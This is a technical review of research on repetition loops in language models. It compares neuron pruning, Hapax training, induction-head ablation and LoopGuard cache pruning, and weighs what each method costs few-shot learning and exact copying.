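In an appendix titled "Utility After Mitigation", Yao and colleagues examine whether Llama-3.1-8B still gives useful answers, using two case studies with four questions in total. In both, they set the latents' activations to 0.01 instead of zero. They contrast this with Farrell and colleagues (2024), who found that setting latents to zero doesn't make a model forget knowledge and that activations have to be negative. But 0.01 is nearly zero, so the different results probably reflect the different goals, since removing knowledge may take a stronger intervention than reducing repetition.

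In the first case study, they switched off ten latents related to names and asked the model three questions. In one, they asked for as many names as possible beginning with "A", giving Alice, Ann and Andrew as examples. The unmodified model cycled through Arthur, Adam, Alan, Alex, Anthony and Andrew. With the latents off, it added only Anna and then asked whether the user could think of any more.

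The repeat score fell from 0.62 to 0.13, but the number of new names also fell from five to one. Yao and colleagues write that answer quality was unaffected. For a user who wanted as many names as possible, the looping answer was arguably better, since its first six entries were correct and easy to separate from the rest. The examples make this question the closest of the four to a few-shot task, and the model stopped answering it almost immediately.

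The other two answers in this case study improved. Asked about the Golden Gate Bridge, the unmodified model wrote a vague introduction before mentioning when it was built, while the altered model immediately wrote that the bridge is in San Francisco. Asked about Lagrange's mean value theorem, the unmodified model wrote that it was useful and easy to prove, while the altered model began to state the theorem.

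In the second case study, the Vatican question, the researchers switched off six latents related to Rome and the Vatican, three of which they call repetition latents, and the model still answered correctly. The model knew this fact from training, so the question tests stored knowledge rather than the use of material in the prompt.

Yao and colleagues list all the repetition latents they found in layers 24 and 29 of Llama-3.1-8B, but those lists include none of the ten name latents from the first case study and none of the three latents from the second. The answers in these case studies therefore don't show the effect of switching off the latents used in the main experiments.

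The appendix doesn't test whether a model can learn a label from examples, reproduce a passage exactly or reuse a rare name. Many of the listed latents respond to names, dates and numbers, which users most need a model to copy correctly. A model may still be able to copy a name with its latent switched off, since Feucht and colleagues found that models often have two ways to copy a word. But this needs testing on each kind of content, because a model might keep copying common words and fail to copy unusual names.

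### Newer work

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published study that switches off repetition latents and then measures few-shot accuracy or exact copying.

Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, come closer to measuring the cost properly, although they edit neurons and other feed-forward components instead of latents. They studied Gemma 4 models, which tend to start repeating themselves when writing long lists. When asked to list the 88 constellations, one model got most of the first 47 entries right, then wrote "Volans" for the other 41.

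Their detector flags a text as a loop if a passage of 5 to 40 tokens repeats at least three times at the end, or if at least four lines in a row have the same content. Frequent use of "the" or a name that recurs throughout a biography doesn't trigger it. In a check against human judgements of 81 outputs, 88% of the texts it flagged were real loops, and it found 82% of all the loops. It would still flag a chorus or a table with identical rows, so it can't fully separate wanted repetition from unwanted.

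To check for damage, Lazaridis and colleagues tested the edited models on instruction following, truthfulness, science questions and school mathematics, and found no statistically detectable losses. They also asked for all 50 U.S. states and counted how many the model named. A similar count would have shown that the answer about names beginning with "A" became less repetitive mainly by becoming shorter. But the tests may have missed real losses, and none of them requires a model to copy a passage exactly or learn an arbitrary label from examples.

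They also show that suppressing all repetition can break code. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that the model has already used. At a strength of 1.30, one Gemma model could no longer write proper Rust code. It replaced the correct command "writeln!", which it had used before, with the nonexistent "writable!". In 22 of 30 attempts, the output ran to the maximum length while its syntax got worse. A strength of 1.15 did not affect the code in their tests. Wang and colleagues' descaling has a similar weakness, since it also doesn't distinguish correct repetition from incorrect repetition.

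*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) instead amplifies repetition latents to make a model repeat endlessly, then trains the model to avoid such outputs. The latents can stay on when people use the finished model, so any harm to copying would come from the training. The team assumed that endless and harmless repetition activate different latents. If the two share latents, switching those off would weaken both. Yao and colleagues' selection method doesn't separate the two kinds of repetition, because it accepts any latent that produces enough repeated words when amplified.

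## Pruning copying neurons and training with less copying

Two studies report that a model can copy less and still do as well or better on few-shot tasks. In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026) removed neurons from trained models. Şahin and colleagues trained models from scratch using a method they call Hapax, which reduces the training incentive to copy. Both groups tested few-shot performance on dozens of tasks, but they targeted different kinds of copying.

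### Repeating an answer from the examples

Ali and colleagues give the prompt "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →", where each number is the word's vowel count. The correct answer is 3. They call an answer of 2 or 5 a copying error, meaning a wrong answer that matches one from the examples. It isn't a loop, because the model repeats the answer only once.

The definition also counts wrong answers that match an example's answer by chance. If vowel counts run from 1 to 8, a prompt with two examples leaves seven possible wrong answers, two of which are in the prompt. If a model chose a wrong answer at random, 29% of its mistakes would count as copying errors. Across the nine models measured, the share was between 38% and 78%. So the models seem to copy, but some of these errors are probably bad guesses, especially since most words have only a few vowels.

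Copying errors may also be a smaller problem on other tasks. When Llama-3-8B counted the objects in a sentence, they made up 10–24% of its mistakes, compared with 50–84% on vowel counting. Pruning lowered the share on object counting to 4–15%.

### Finding the copying neurons

Ali and colleagues generated 400 vowel-counting prompts with two examples each and made sure the correct answer never appeared in the examples. They used 300 of them to score neurons using a method called Integrated Gradients.

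1. Take a prompt where the model wrongly gives one of the example answers, and measure the gap G between the probability of the example answers and the probability of the correct one.
2. Scale a neuron's weights w from zero up to their normal value in 20 steps, and measure at each step how quickly G changes.
3. Add up the changes. Leaving out some details, the neuron's score is w · ∫₀¹ ∂G(αw)/∂w dα, where α is the fraction of the normal weight.
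4. Rescale the scores and average them over all the prompts.

For a neuron scaled on its own, the integral is the gap G with the neuron intact minus G with it set to zero. If zeroing a neuron would shrink G from 0.30 to 0.22, its score is 0.08 before rescaling. The score is therefore a more causal measure than the activation difference Hiraoka and Inui used to find repetition neurons.

They used the other 100 prompts to decide how much to prune. They tried removing the top 1% to 10% of neurons in each layer and kept the setting with the best accuracy on vowel counting. For the ten models whose settings they list, that setting removed 3–8% of the neurons in a single layer. In GPT-2 Small, it removed 5% of the first layer's neurons, or about 154 of the model's 36,864 feed-forward neurons.

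In three of the transformers (GPT-2 Small, OPT-350M and Bloom-1.1B), the first layer was the best one to prune. An induction circuit needs attention heads in two different layers, so first-layer neurons can't be contributing to copying errors by responding to the output of an induction head.

The selection also does not test whether useful copying survives. Copying an example answer is wrong in all 400 prompts, so a setting that destroyed all copying could still have come out best.

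### How much pruning helped

The main experiments covered 18 few-shot tasks, including changing case, forming plurals and naming capitals. They used GPT-2, Bloom, OPT and Mamba models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Mamba is not a transformer and has no attention heads, so the method isn't tied to one architecture. Ali and colleagues also tested Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on other tasks.

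They compared pruning with the removal of an equal share of random neurons in three small models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | Examples | Intact | Copying neurons pruned | Random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, antonyms | 1 | 6 | 19 | 8 |
| GPT-2 Small, antonyms | 4 | 11 | 25 | 13 |
| GPT-2 Small, uppercase | 1 | 24 | 53 | 34 |
| GPT-2 Small, uppercase | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
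| OPT-350M, antonyms | 1 | 20 | 29 | 20 |
| OPT-350M, antonyms | 4 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| OPT-350M, uppercase | 1 | 24 | 51 | 23 |
| OPT-350M, uppercase | 4 | 92 | 97 | 92 |
| Bloom-560M, uppercase | 1 | 76 | 81 | 76 |
| Bloom-560M, uppercase | 4 | 96 | 98 | 95 |

(Ali and colleagues also list antonym results for Bloom-560M, but these match the figures they give elsewhere for Bloom-1.1B.)

Random pruning mostly changed little, so the choice of neurons matters. The exception was GPT-2 Small on the uppercase task with one example, where random pruning gave a 10-point improvement, compared with 29 points from pruning the copying neurons. Fine-tuning three small models on vowel counting did not improve their few-shot accuracy, so the gains from pruning don't come simply from using that task.

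Pruning helped a larger model much less. On four grammar tasks, it raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 Small by 9 to 13 points, depending on the number of examples. Llama-3-8B gained 5 points with one example but only 1 point with four, when its accuracy was already 89%. Copying errors may be mostly a problem of small models with few examples. The group didn't have the computing budget to test larger models.

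### Tasks that need copying

In four of the 18 tasks, the model has to pick the first, last, largest or smallest item of a list in the prompt, as in "q, b, e, s → q". Across the eight transformers for which Ali and colleagues give exact results, accuracy on these tasks fell in only 13 of 128 comparisons, and never by more than 4 points. This shows that pruning doesn't stop a model from using words in its prompt. But each answer is a single item copied from the new case, not from the solved examples, so these tasks don't test whether a pruned model can reproduce a passage.

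The ICLEval benchmark tests copying more directly, since it includes exact copying of structured and unstructured text. Pruning raised the copying scores of all three Llama models by 1 to 5 points. RULER tests whether a model can retrieve specific items from long texts. Pruning lowered Llama-3.1-Instruct's average score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens only from 98.4% to 98.2%.

These are the most direct tests of copying in the studies that prune or suppress neurons, and they suggest that most exact copying survived. However, Ali and colleagues report no random-neuron control for them, and RULER scores on shorter texts are near 100%, which makes differences there hard to detect.

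Pruning also seems to have damaged Llama-3-8B. It raised the model's perplexity on a fixed set of Wikipedia text from 5.18 to 5.82 (12%), while most other models changed by less than 2%. Ali and colleagues describe the harm as minimal, but a rise of this size could hide a serious loss of copying. Llama-3-8B gained at most 3 points on each part of ICLEval, so it isn't clear that pruning was worthwhile for it.

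### What happens to the task summary

To find out why pruning helps, Ali and colleagues used task vectors, which Hendel and colleagues introduced in 2023. To get a task vector, the experimenter gives the model some solved examples and saves its activation just before it answers. The experimenter then inserts that activation into a run without examples. If the model now turns "cat" into "cats", the activation must carry the instruction to form plurals. Task vectors are similar to the function vectors that Todd and colleagues found, but they come from the whole residual stream instead of chosen attention heads.

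Task vectors taken from pruned models gave higher accuracy than those from intact models. OPT-2.7B and Bloom-560M, for example, both improved on plurals and capitals. The vectors were used in runs without examples, where the model has no example answers to copy, so the higher accuracy suggests that pruning improved the summary of the task itself. Ali and colleagues conclude that the copying neurons had been interfering with the model's recognition of the task. A comparison with task vectors from randomly pruned models would have made this more convincing, but they don't report one.

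They also checked how pruning affected induction heads in Llama 2 and Llama 3. The 2% of heads with the highest induction scores contributed about 6% more to the models' answers after pruning. So pruning these neurons doesn't suppress induction heads, and the few-shot gains are not evidence that a model can do without those heads.

### Training without credit for copying

Hapax does target induction. Its name comes from *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss in predicting every token. Hapax leaves out the loss on any token that an induction head could have predicted, meaning one that followed the same token earlier in the context window.

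Take the sentence "the cat sat on the mat and the cat sat still", and suppose that each word is one token.

- The second "cat" doesn't count, because "the cat" has already appeared.
- The second "sat" doesn't count either, because "cat sat" has already appeared.
- The third "the" counts, because "and the" is new. A single repeated word isn't enough.
- "Still" counts, because "sat still" is new.

The model still reads all the words. The loss is the average over the tokens that count,

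L = −(1/|U|) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over the positions t in U

where U is the set of those positions.

"Mat" also counts toward the loss. After the second "the", an induction head would wrongly promote "cat". Training penalizes the model for this mistake but gives it no credit when the same head correctly predicts the second "cat". Over a whole training run, copying the continuation of a matching token can therefore only raise the loss, so Hapax actively discourages this copying as well as removing the reward for it.

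Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a Hapax model, each with 1 billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens, but excluded 13.2 billion of those tokens from the Hapax model's loss. They also trained a stricter version that treats similar tokens as identical, such as "National" with and without a leading space. This version excluded 52.5% of the tokens from the loss, and they use it as a stress test because it also discards useful training signal.

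### What the Hapax model lost

The Hapax model became much worse at verbatim copying. Şahin and colleagues showed it 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and tested whether it produced the last one. At the end of training, its accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, and the stricter version's accuracy was 89% lower.

Training on fewer tokens doesn't explain the Hapax model's weaker copying. After 5,000 steps, a control model trained with the same number of tokens left out at random completed 93.5% of the random sequences, almost the same as the ordinary model's 93.7%, while the Hapax model completed 13.3%. If the ordinary model stayed near its earlier level, the Hapax model had recovered to about 30% by the end of its 19,900 steps, even though its training never rewarded copying.

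Only one of the Hapax model's 128 attention heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Six of the Hapax model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the logit of the token they should have copied. One would expect this from a model whose training penalizes wrong copies but doesn't reward correct ones.

The table compares percent accuracy on several five-shot tasks. It includes a second pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters. The average for extractive tasks is calculated from Şahin and colleagues' individual results.

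| Task | Ordinary, 1B | Hapax, 1B | Ordinary, 2.8B | Hapax, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of three words | 94.9 | 19.1 | 72.3 | 32.6 |
| Person named in a sentence | 72.0 | 19.9 | 58.3 | 12.1 |
| Average, 28 extractive tasks | 51.3 | 30.2 | 49.2 | 30.8 |
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 | 48.7 | 61.4 |
| Singular to plural | 63.9 | 76.6 | 71.2 | 82.9 |
| French to English | 11.0 | 11.9 | 19.2 | 25.1 |
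| Average, 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 23.0 | 25.2 |
| Average, answer kept out of examples | 15.1 | 22.1 | 18.4 | 30.3 |

The losses on extractive tasks are severe. When asked for the first of three words, the smaller Hapax model was right 19% of the time. Picking one of the three at random would score 33%, so the model must often have answered with something that wasn't in the list. Accuracy at finding the person named in a sentence, a task close to extracting names from a document, fell from 72% to 20%. In the larger pair, the Hapax model did significantly worse on all 28 extractive tasks.

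The Hapax model was also worse at predicting ordinary text. After 5,000 steps, its loss on validation text was 3.76 nats, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the model that skipped random tokens. Its perplexity was therefore about 43, compared with 14 for the ordinary model. Much of the gap presumably comes from repeated names and phrases, which the Hapax model has learned not to predict.

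### What it kept

On tasks whose answer isn't in the prompt, the Hapax models did about as well as the ordinary ones, and sometimes better. Function-vector heads and concept heads still formed, and the function-vector heads still mattered for these tasks. The results for capitals and plurals are the most convincing because these tasks have many possible answers and the right one rarely appears in the examples.

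The averages from tests that keep the answer out of the examples probably overstate how good Hapax is. Sentiment analysis, for example, has two labels, so if the right answer is "positive" and the examples can't contain it, all five must be "negative". A model that merely avoids repeating the label in the examples would answer "positive" and be right. The larger Hapax model scored 86.7% in this setting but only 28.8% when both labels could appear in the examples, while the ordinary model scored 20.6% and 61.9% respectively. These scores are weak evidence of whether either model understood the task, because the ordinary model repeated the label it saw and the Hapax model seems to have avoided it.

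Hapax might also help simply because the model got more practice, in effect, on text that can't be copied. The loss is an average over the tokens that count toward it, so each of them has about 1.5 times as much weight as in ordinary training. The random control doesn't rule this out, because many of the tokens it kept could be copied.

Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must develop strong induction heads before it can infer tasks. The two models began to improve on abstractive tasks at about the same point in training. Yet the Hapax model seemed to get worse at in-context learning throughout training by Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. In two further runs with different random seeds, the measure eventually turned negative. When Şahin and colleagues restricted the measure to tokens that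 can't be copied, the difference between the models disappeared.

### How the paper changed

The paper first appeared in November 2025 as *In-Context Learning Without Copying*. Şahin and colleagues have since renamed it *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, and the EMNLP conference accepted it in 2026. The new title fits the results better because the Hapax model still copies some random sequences.

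The claims in the current version are also more cautious. A section was renamed from "Performance Increase for Abstractive ICL" to "Abstractive ICL Capabilities", and the conclusion in the abstract is only that the link between induction circuits and abstractive tasks is "weaker than previously hypothesized". But the evidence is stronger, because it now includes the 2.8-billion-parameter models and the two further seeds, which showed the same pattern.

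### Removing a component or never relying on it

Removing a component from a trained model can hurt performance more than training the model to work without it. Once an induction head forms, it reduces the loss on repeated phrases, which leaves less pressure to develop other mechanisms that could do some of the same work. Later layers also adjust to its output. After training, the remaining weights can't adapt to the head's removal. If the head never becomes useful, training can spread its work among other components from the start.

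Şahin and colleagues have a little direct evidence for this. Removing two previous-token heads hurt the ordinary model much more than the Hapax model, which fits the idea that the ordinary model had come to rely on those heads. But the evidence covers only two heads in one pair of models, and previous-token heads do more than support induction.

Training can also undo the removal of induction heads. In a 160-million-parameter model, Şahin and colleagues reset the weights of every head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3. The model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as one they left alone. They suspect that the optimizer, which carries momentum from earlier updates, kept pushing heads in the same direction. When they also reset the optimizer's state for those heads, training got stuck and prefix-matching scores rose in all heads.

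They also tried penalizing the attention pattern of induction heads. Prefix-matching scores fell, but the model could still copy random sequences because it learned to get the information from a neighbouring position. A low prefix-matching score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has stopped copying. A model tends to learn some way to copy as long as copying reduces the loss, so they changed what the loss rewards instead of targeting the heads.

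But removal after training doesn't always harm other abilities. Feucht and colleagues found that removing token induction heads from Llama-2-7B damaged exact copying but not translation, and Hapax training had much the same effect. The two methods would probably differ most clearly on Crosbie and Shutova's "Foo" and "Bar" letter tasks, which Llama-3-8B could barely do without its strongest induction heads. Şahin and colleagues didn't include tasks with arbitrary labels, so it isn't known whether a model trained with Hapax would learn another way to solve them. To compare the methods fairly, researchers could remove induction heads from the ordinary model until it copied as badly as the Hapax model, then give both the same tasks.

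### What small models can't show

The Hapax models are small and weak at many of the tasks. On Polish to English, the 1-billion-parameter models scored 1.7% and 2.2%, so "retained" means only that neither model could do the task. A more capable model might lose an ability that these models never had.

Larger models may also organise their abilities differently. Feucht and colleagues found that copying tokens and copying words were less separate in a Pythia model than in models trained on far more data. Şahin and colleagues used Pythia's design and training settings and trained their main models on only 41.7 billion tokens, so their results may not carry over to a model trained on trillions. If the separation grows with more training, suppressing induction might harm translation even less in a large model. But Hapax would probably damage other things large models do that these tests don't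 cover, such as editing a long program or following a chain of reasoning that keeps returning to earlier lines, because they depend on reusing text from the context.

On abstractive tasks, the Hapax model did slightly worse than the ordinary model at 1 billion parameters and slightly better at 2.8 billion. The result at the larger size is somewhat reassuring, but two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend.

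### Open-ended text

Neither study counted how often its models looped. Ali and colleagues' only open-ended test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares two answers to a user's request. On half of the test set, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the pruned Llama 2 to the intact one in 51.5% of comparisons, close to a tie. A judge would probably mark down an answer that looped, but an overall preference doesn't show how often that happened. The pruned neurons promote a single wrong answer after a few examples, so there is no particular reason to expect that removing them would stop a model from repeating its own sentences.

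Şahin and colleagues have more suggestive evidence. They had GPT-4o-mini rate 100 continuations from each model for fluency. It rated 84 of the ordinary model's texts as not fluent, but only 14 of the Hapax model's. They attribute the poor ratings to early repetition. In one example, the prompt described a woman who had died after a long illness. The ordinary model called her a beloved member of the "St. Louis St. Louis St. Louis" and kept repeating the name to the end. The Hapax model wrote a short biography.

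The biography isn't very good, since it makes her a member of the New England Patriots, the Boston Red Sox and the Boston Celtics. A fluency rating doesn't measure whether the facts make sense or whether a text uses the right names from the prompt. The Hapax model's results on extractive tasks suggest that its texts might not use the right names. Counting the loops in these 200 texts would be easy and would show how much of the improvement in fluency comes from less repetition. Adding continuations from the model that skipped random tokens to the count would then show whether the missing reward for copying was responsible.

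## Whether removing copying components stops loops

Losing exact quotation is justified only if the loops stop, which depends on what keeps them running. Mahaut and Franzon's comparison of spontaneous and prompted loops in Pythia-1.4B suggests that not all loops run on induction heads, so removing even many of these heads may not end every loop. The two kinds of loop shared two heads but differed in most other ways.

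### Spontaneous and prompted repetition

In the prompted loops, the model's confidence in each next token started low and became high around the second cycle. A few attention heads contributed most of the repetition, while others counteracted it, more strongly as the text went on. In the spontaneous loops, confidence was high from the early cycles, and heads throughout the network each contributed a little. The model also attended disproportionately to tokens that carry little information. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a model falls back on repetition when it can't retrieve anything relevant from its context.

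Spontaneous looping appeared early in training, and no dedicated set of heads ever formed for it. The heads responsible for prompted repetition specialised gradually.

Some of the difference in confidence may come from how the texts were made. In a spontaneous loop, greedy decoding selected every token, so each token was already the model's most probable choice when it first appeared. In a prompted loop, the researchers supplied the first copies, which need not have been probable under the model. The difference in heads is harder to explain this way, although a token that is probable for many reasons will also tend to get support from many heads.

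The study's only intervention was to change how the model picks its tokens. Top-p sampling draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so a value near 0 amounts to greedy decoding and a value of 1 allows any token. With p below 0.5, nearly all the texts still looped, though often on a different passage. Once the text contained several cycles, even high values of p broke far fewer loops. The prompted loops then kept repeating the same passage, while the spontaneous ones varied more.

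High confidence could produce much of this resistance by itself. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 always selects a token that has a probability of 0.99, whatever gave it that probability. So the sampling results can't show which heads a loop depends on. A more direct test would remove the heads that specialise in prompted repetition and count how many loops of each kind remain.

The separation may also depend on model size. In Pythia-70M, the same two heads dominated in both conditions. Pythia-6.9B looked more like the 1.4-billion-parameter model, but Mahaut and Franzon ran it at reduced numerical precision and warn that this makes its results less safe to interpret. They also conclude that smaller models loop more often, but only the smallest model clearly differed, looping in 98.9% of continuations. The other two looped at similar rates, 82.5% and 83.1%.

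### What two mechanisms would mean for the trade-off

If spontaneous loops don't rely much on the heads that do prompted copying, removing those heads does more harm than good. Suppose that 20 of a model's 100 loops depend on the copying heads and the other 80 depend on mechanisms spread across many components. Removing the heads can stop at most 20 loops, but it weakens quotation in every text the model writes, including texts that would never have looped.

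This separation also means that an intervention that acted only on spontaneous repetition might not impair quotation. But Mahaut and Franzon found no small set of heads responsible for spontaneous repetition that such an intervention could target. A diffuse cause would also help explain why zeroing repetition neurons stopped only a minority of loops.

When Doan and colleagues removed the top 3% of heads from Llama-3.1-8B, loops fell sharply, though they rebounded when more heads were removed. The initial drop looks like evidence against a diffuse cause, but it may depend on the starting texts, which were ten randomly sampled tokens. Mahaut and Franzon think that a model without rich context may default to copying earlier tokens. If so, these loops may resemble prompted loops more than loops that begin halfway through a real document do. Running the same ablation on loops from both random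 tokens and real documents would show whether the starting text matters.

### More repetition without induction heads

An independent project, posted on the forum LessWrong without peer review, got the opposite result in GPT-2 small. It began with one prompt, "The capital of India is". The intact model's top prediction was "home", and ablating its induction heads changed the prediction to "India", a word already in the prompt.

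The project then measured local repetition by counting repeated tokens inside a 20-token window and averaging over many windows. Ablating the top six induction heads raised this measure by an average of 0.3065, while ablating other heads chosen at random lowered it by 0.0170. If the measure is a share of the window, the increase is about six more repeated tokens in every 20.

For most heads, removing that head alone made no significant difference. The effect was largest with about four heads removed and declined beyond that, which the author attributes to output so random that it no longer contained any pattern. The effect was smaller but still statistically significant in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters compared with 124 million in GPT-2 small.

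The project also restored original activations in the ablated model, which recovered 96.5% of the difference. The comparison with random heads is better evidence, because if the restored activations were the outputs of the ablated heads, this test mostly undid the ablation and a figure near 100% would be unsurprising.

### How both results could be true

Doan and colleagues tested whether removing heads ends a loop, using texts that had already begun to loop. The GPT-2 project tested whether removal makes a model more repetitive in general, by comparing intact and ablated models on a range of prompts. Removing induction heads could have both effects.

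The measures also detect different kinds of repetition. Mahaut and Franzon found that cycles in the larger Pythia models averaged about 25 tokens. A sentence of 25 different tokens, repeated forever, never repeats a token within a 20-token window, so it would score zero on the GPT-2 project's measure. A text that isn't looping but keeps reusing "the", "city" and "India" would score much higher. If ablation replaced sentence-long loops with clumsy prose that reused the same few words, the measure would rise while the number of loops fell.

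The project's entropy results support the same conclusion. Removing the top induction heads together made the model's predictions slightly more spread out, which the author could not reconcile with the extra repetition. In an established loop, the model normally gives the next token a very high probability. More repetition with less certain predictions looks more like a weakened model reusing nearby words than like a loop.

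Model size could matter too. The effect was already weaker in GPT-2 medium, and Llama-3.1-8B is about 65 times the size of GPT-2 small. But size alone doesn't explain why the effect would reverse. If GPT-2 small resembles Pythia-70M, where the same heads served both kinds of repetition, removing those heads should have stopped more loops in GPT-2 small than in a large model.

The share of heads removed does not by itself explain why the results differ. The peak in GPT-2 small came with four of its 144 heads removed, or about 3%, and removing the same share sharply reduced loops in Llama-3.1-8B. But in Llama that share is 31 heads, and losing one head of a small group may have different effects from losing most of the group.

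The result could also come from general damage caused by zeroing heads. The comparison with random heads makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because induction heads may write larger outputs than a typical head. The project also found that some heads in the first layer had unusually large effects, so it matters which layers the random heads came from. Mean ablation would be a fairer test than zeroing.

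Some of the removed heads may also have suppressed copying, as Şahin and colleagues found for some heads with high prefix-matching scores. Removing such a head would encourage repetition. Checking the sign of each head's effect on the logits before removing it would show whether this happened in GPT-2.

### Edits that stop some loops and start others

Lazaridis and colleagues tested permanent edits on whole generations, including texts that had not looped before, so they could count new loops as well as removed ones. Across four Gemma 4 models, their edits to feed-forward components reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 generations that they had not used to choose the edits.

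The details fit the idea that more than one component can sustain a loop. In the smallest model, zeroing the three neurons that most favoured looping reduced loops from 13 to 4 in 128 generations. The remaining four also got stuck on constellation names, but the names differed between runs, which suggests that other neurons could sustain the same failure. Multiplying the top neuron's output weights by −1, so that it counteracted looping, removed all 13 loops.

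That single-neuron edit did much worse on new prompts and seeds. It resolved five of six loops but introduced three new ones, so the total fell from six to four, which could easily be chance. Testing only the six original loops would have given a success rate of 83%.

The researchers also didn't find a stable set of neurons responsible for the loops. For each of several loops on the same prompt, they ranked neurons by how much they contributed to it. The rankings barely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.056 in one model and 0.122 in another. They then compared their chosen edit with equally large edits to random components. The chosen edit did clearly better in some models, but no better in the 26-billion-parameter model.

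A model can also stop repeating itself without finishing its answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, an edit to 100 neurons removed detected repetition from 111 of 181 looping texts and introduced it in 34 others. Of the 111, 57 ended naturally and 54 ran to the token limit. Training the model on pairs of better and worse continuations removed every detected loop in the same test, but 113 of the 181 texts still hit the limit.

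With output limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the two larger Gemma models often fell into what Lazaridis and colleagues call doom looping. One spent thousands of tokens on the title of a television episode, correcting itself and starting again. Many of these texts never repeat a passage exactly, so removing the components that copy text exactly would probably not help. Lazaridis and colleagues suspect that the model lacks the relevant fact. Mahaut and Franzon similarly describe spontaneous loops as a fallback, but their account concerns material in the context rather than knowledge from training.

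### Choosing among induction heads

If removing all induction heads harms in-context learning too much, it might be possible to remove only those that contribute most to loops. Induction heads don't all behave the same way. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied a cluster of induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They gave the model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and recorded where each head attended.

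One head attended mainly to the most recent repetition, one mainly to the first, and one to all of them about equally. A fourth also spread its attention over the repetitions, but included the tokens around the expected token. When the researchers scrambled the words of the third repetition, the third and fourth heads almost stopped attending to it.

They also made three scrambled versions of the phrase and showed each one three times in a random order. All three contained the same words, so a head that matched only the current word would find a match in every version. Most of the heads attended more to the version that matched the current context. One at first attended to all three alike, then switched to the matching version after the third repetition. These heads therefore do more than the strict A B … A circuit, which uses only one preceding token.

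The most promising way to choose which heads to remove is by whether they favour recent or early repetitions. Suppose a model has to quote a clause from the start of a contract but has just written a garbled version of it. A head that favours the latest occurrence would promote the garbled wording, while a head that favours the first would promote the original. Removing the head that favours the latest occurrence might weaken a loop that depends on recent text without doing much harm to quotation from a document.

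But this advantage probably disappears once a loop is running. Every cycle contains the same tokens in the same order, so a head promotes the same next token whether it attends to the first cycle or the last. Sensitivity to context doesn't help either, because the context is identical in each cycle. Any selective ablation would have to act at the start of the loop, while the earlier text still contains a different continuation.

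Saanum and Schulz recorded attention but didn't remove any heads, so it isn't known whether any of these heads causes loops. Their evidence comes from only one layer of one model and variations on one phrase. A useful next experiment would remove heads that prefer recent occurrences and, separately, an equal number that prefer early ones, then compare the effects on loops and quotation accuracy.

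### Intervening only after a loop starts

Another way to limit the harm to in-context learning is to intervene only once the model starts looping. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this by removing entries from the model's cache instead of disabling its heads. The cache stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. If the entries for a passage are removed, no head in any layer can attend to it.

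LoopGuard monitors the last 256 tokens of output for three warning signs.

- Fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct.
- The text compresses to less than 12% of its length.
- The model has given its top choice a probability above 0.9 for more than six steps in a row.

If enough of these agree, and a further check finds that the repetition persists, the method cuts the repeating passage out of the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, an evenly spaced sample of the distant text, and part of the recent text, up to 1,024 tokens in all. It then waits at least 32 steps before acting again.

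The test prompts were designed to cause loops, and with an ordinary cache Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B looped in 93.5% to 100% of runs. LoopGuard reduced this to 1.3% to 2.7%. The timing of the pruning mattered a great deal. A version that pruned the cache all the time still looped in 79.8% of runs, even though it intervened 12.5 times per text, compared with 4.8 for the full LoopGuard method.

These rates overstate how completely the loops disappear. A run counts as a loop only if it reaches at least 2,480 of the permitted 2,500 tokens, so a text that repeats itself for several hundred tokens and then stops doesn't count. The definition also uses the same thresholds for distinct tokens and compression that trigger the method. Cutting out the repeated text breaks a loop but doesn't remove its cause. If a typical text needs four or five interventions, the model is probably starting to loop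 again after each one.

One half of the benchmark uses prompts with instructions to draft, correct, expand and repeat, so some of the repetition comes from following instructions. The baseline rates are therefore a poor guide to how often these models loop in normal use.

LoopGuard leaves the model unchanged until it detects signs of a loop. For ordinary copying, this is a clear advantage over Wang and colleagues' step-based descaling, which weakens the heads whether or not the text loops. LoopGuard's first two warning signs also depend only on the output. A model that quotes a contract clause once repeats text from its prompt but not from its own output, so a single accurate quotation shouldn't trigger the method, although a long chorus still might.

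An intervention by LoopGuard could severely impair in-context learning. If the cache held 8,000 tokens and LoopGuard kept 1,024, an evenly spaced sample would include at most about six tokens of a 50-token clause. The surviving entries carry some information about their neighbours, so the model might still recover the clause's rough meaning, but it would have trouble reproducing the wording. LoopGuard would thin out solved examples in a few-shot prompt in the same way. The deleted entries don't come back when the loop ends, whereas an experimenter could switch a head or neuron back on.

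Xu, Wu and colleagues checked whether LoopGuard harms performance on 2WikiMultiHopQA, in which a model answers questions by combining facts from a long text. LoopGuard scored an F1 of 53.61, compared with 50.49 for the full cache. But the answers are usually a name or a short phrase, and LoopGuard can't intervene in the first 64 generated tokens, so it should not have intervened on most questions. The three-point gain is therefore unexplained, and the test doesn't show how much an intervention harms performance.

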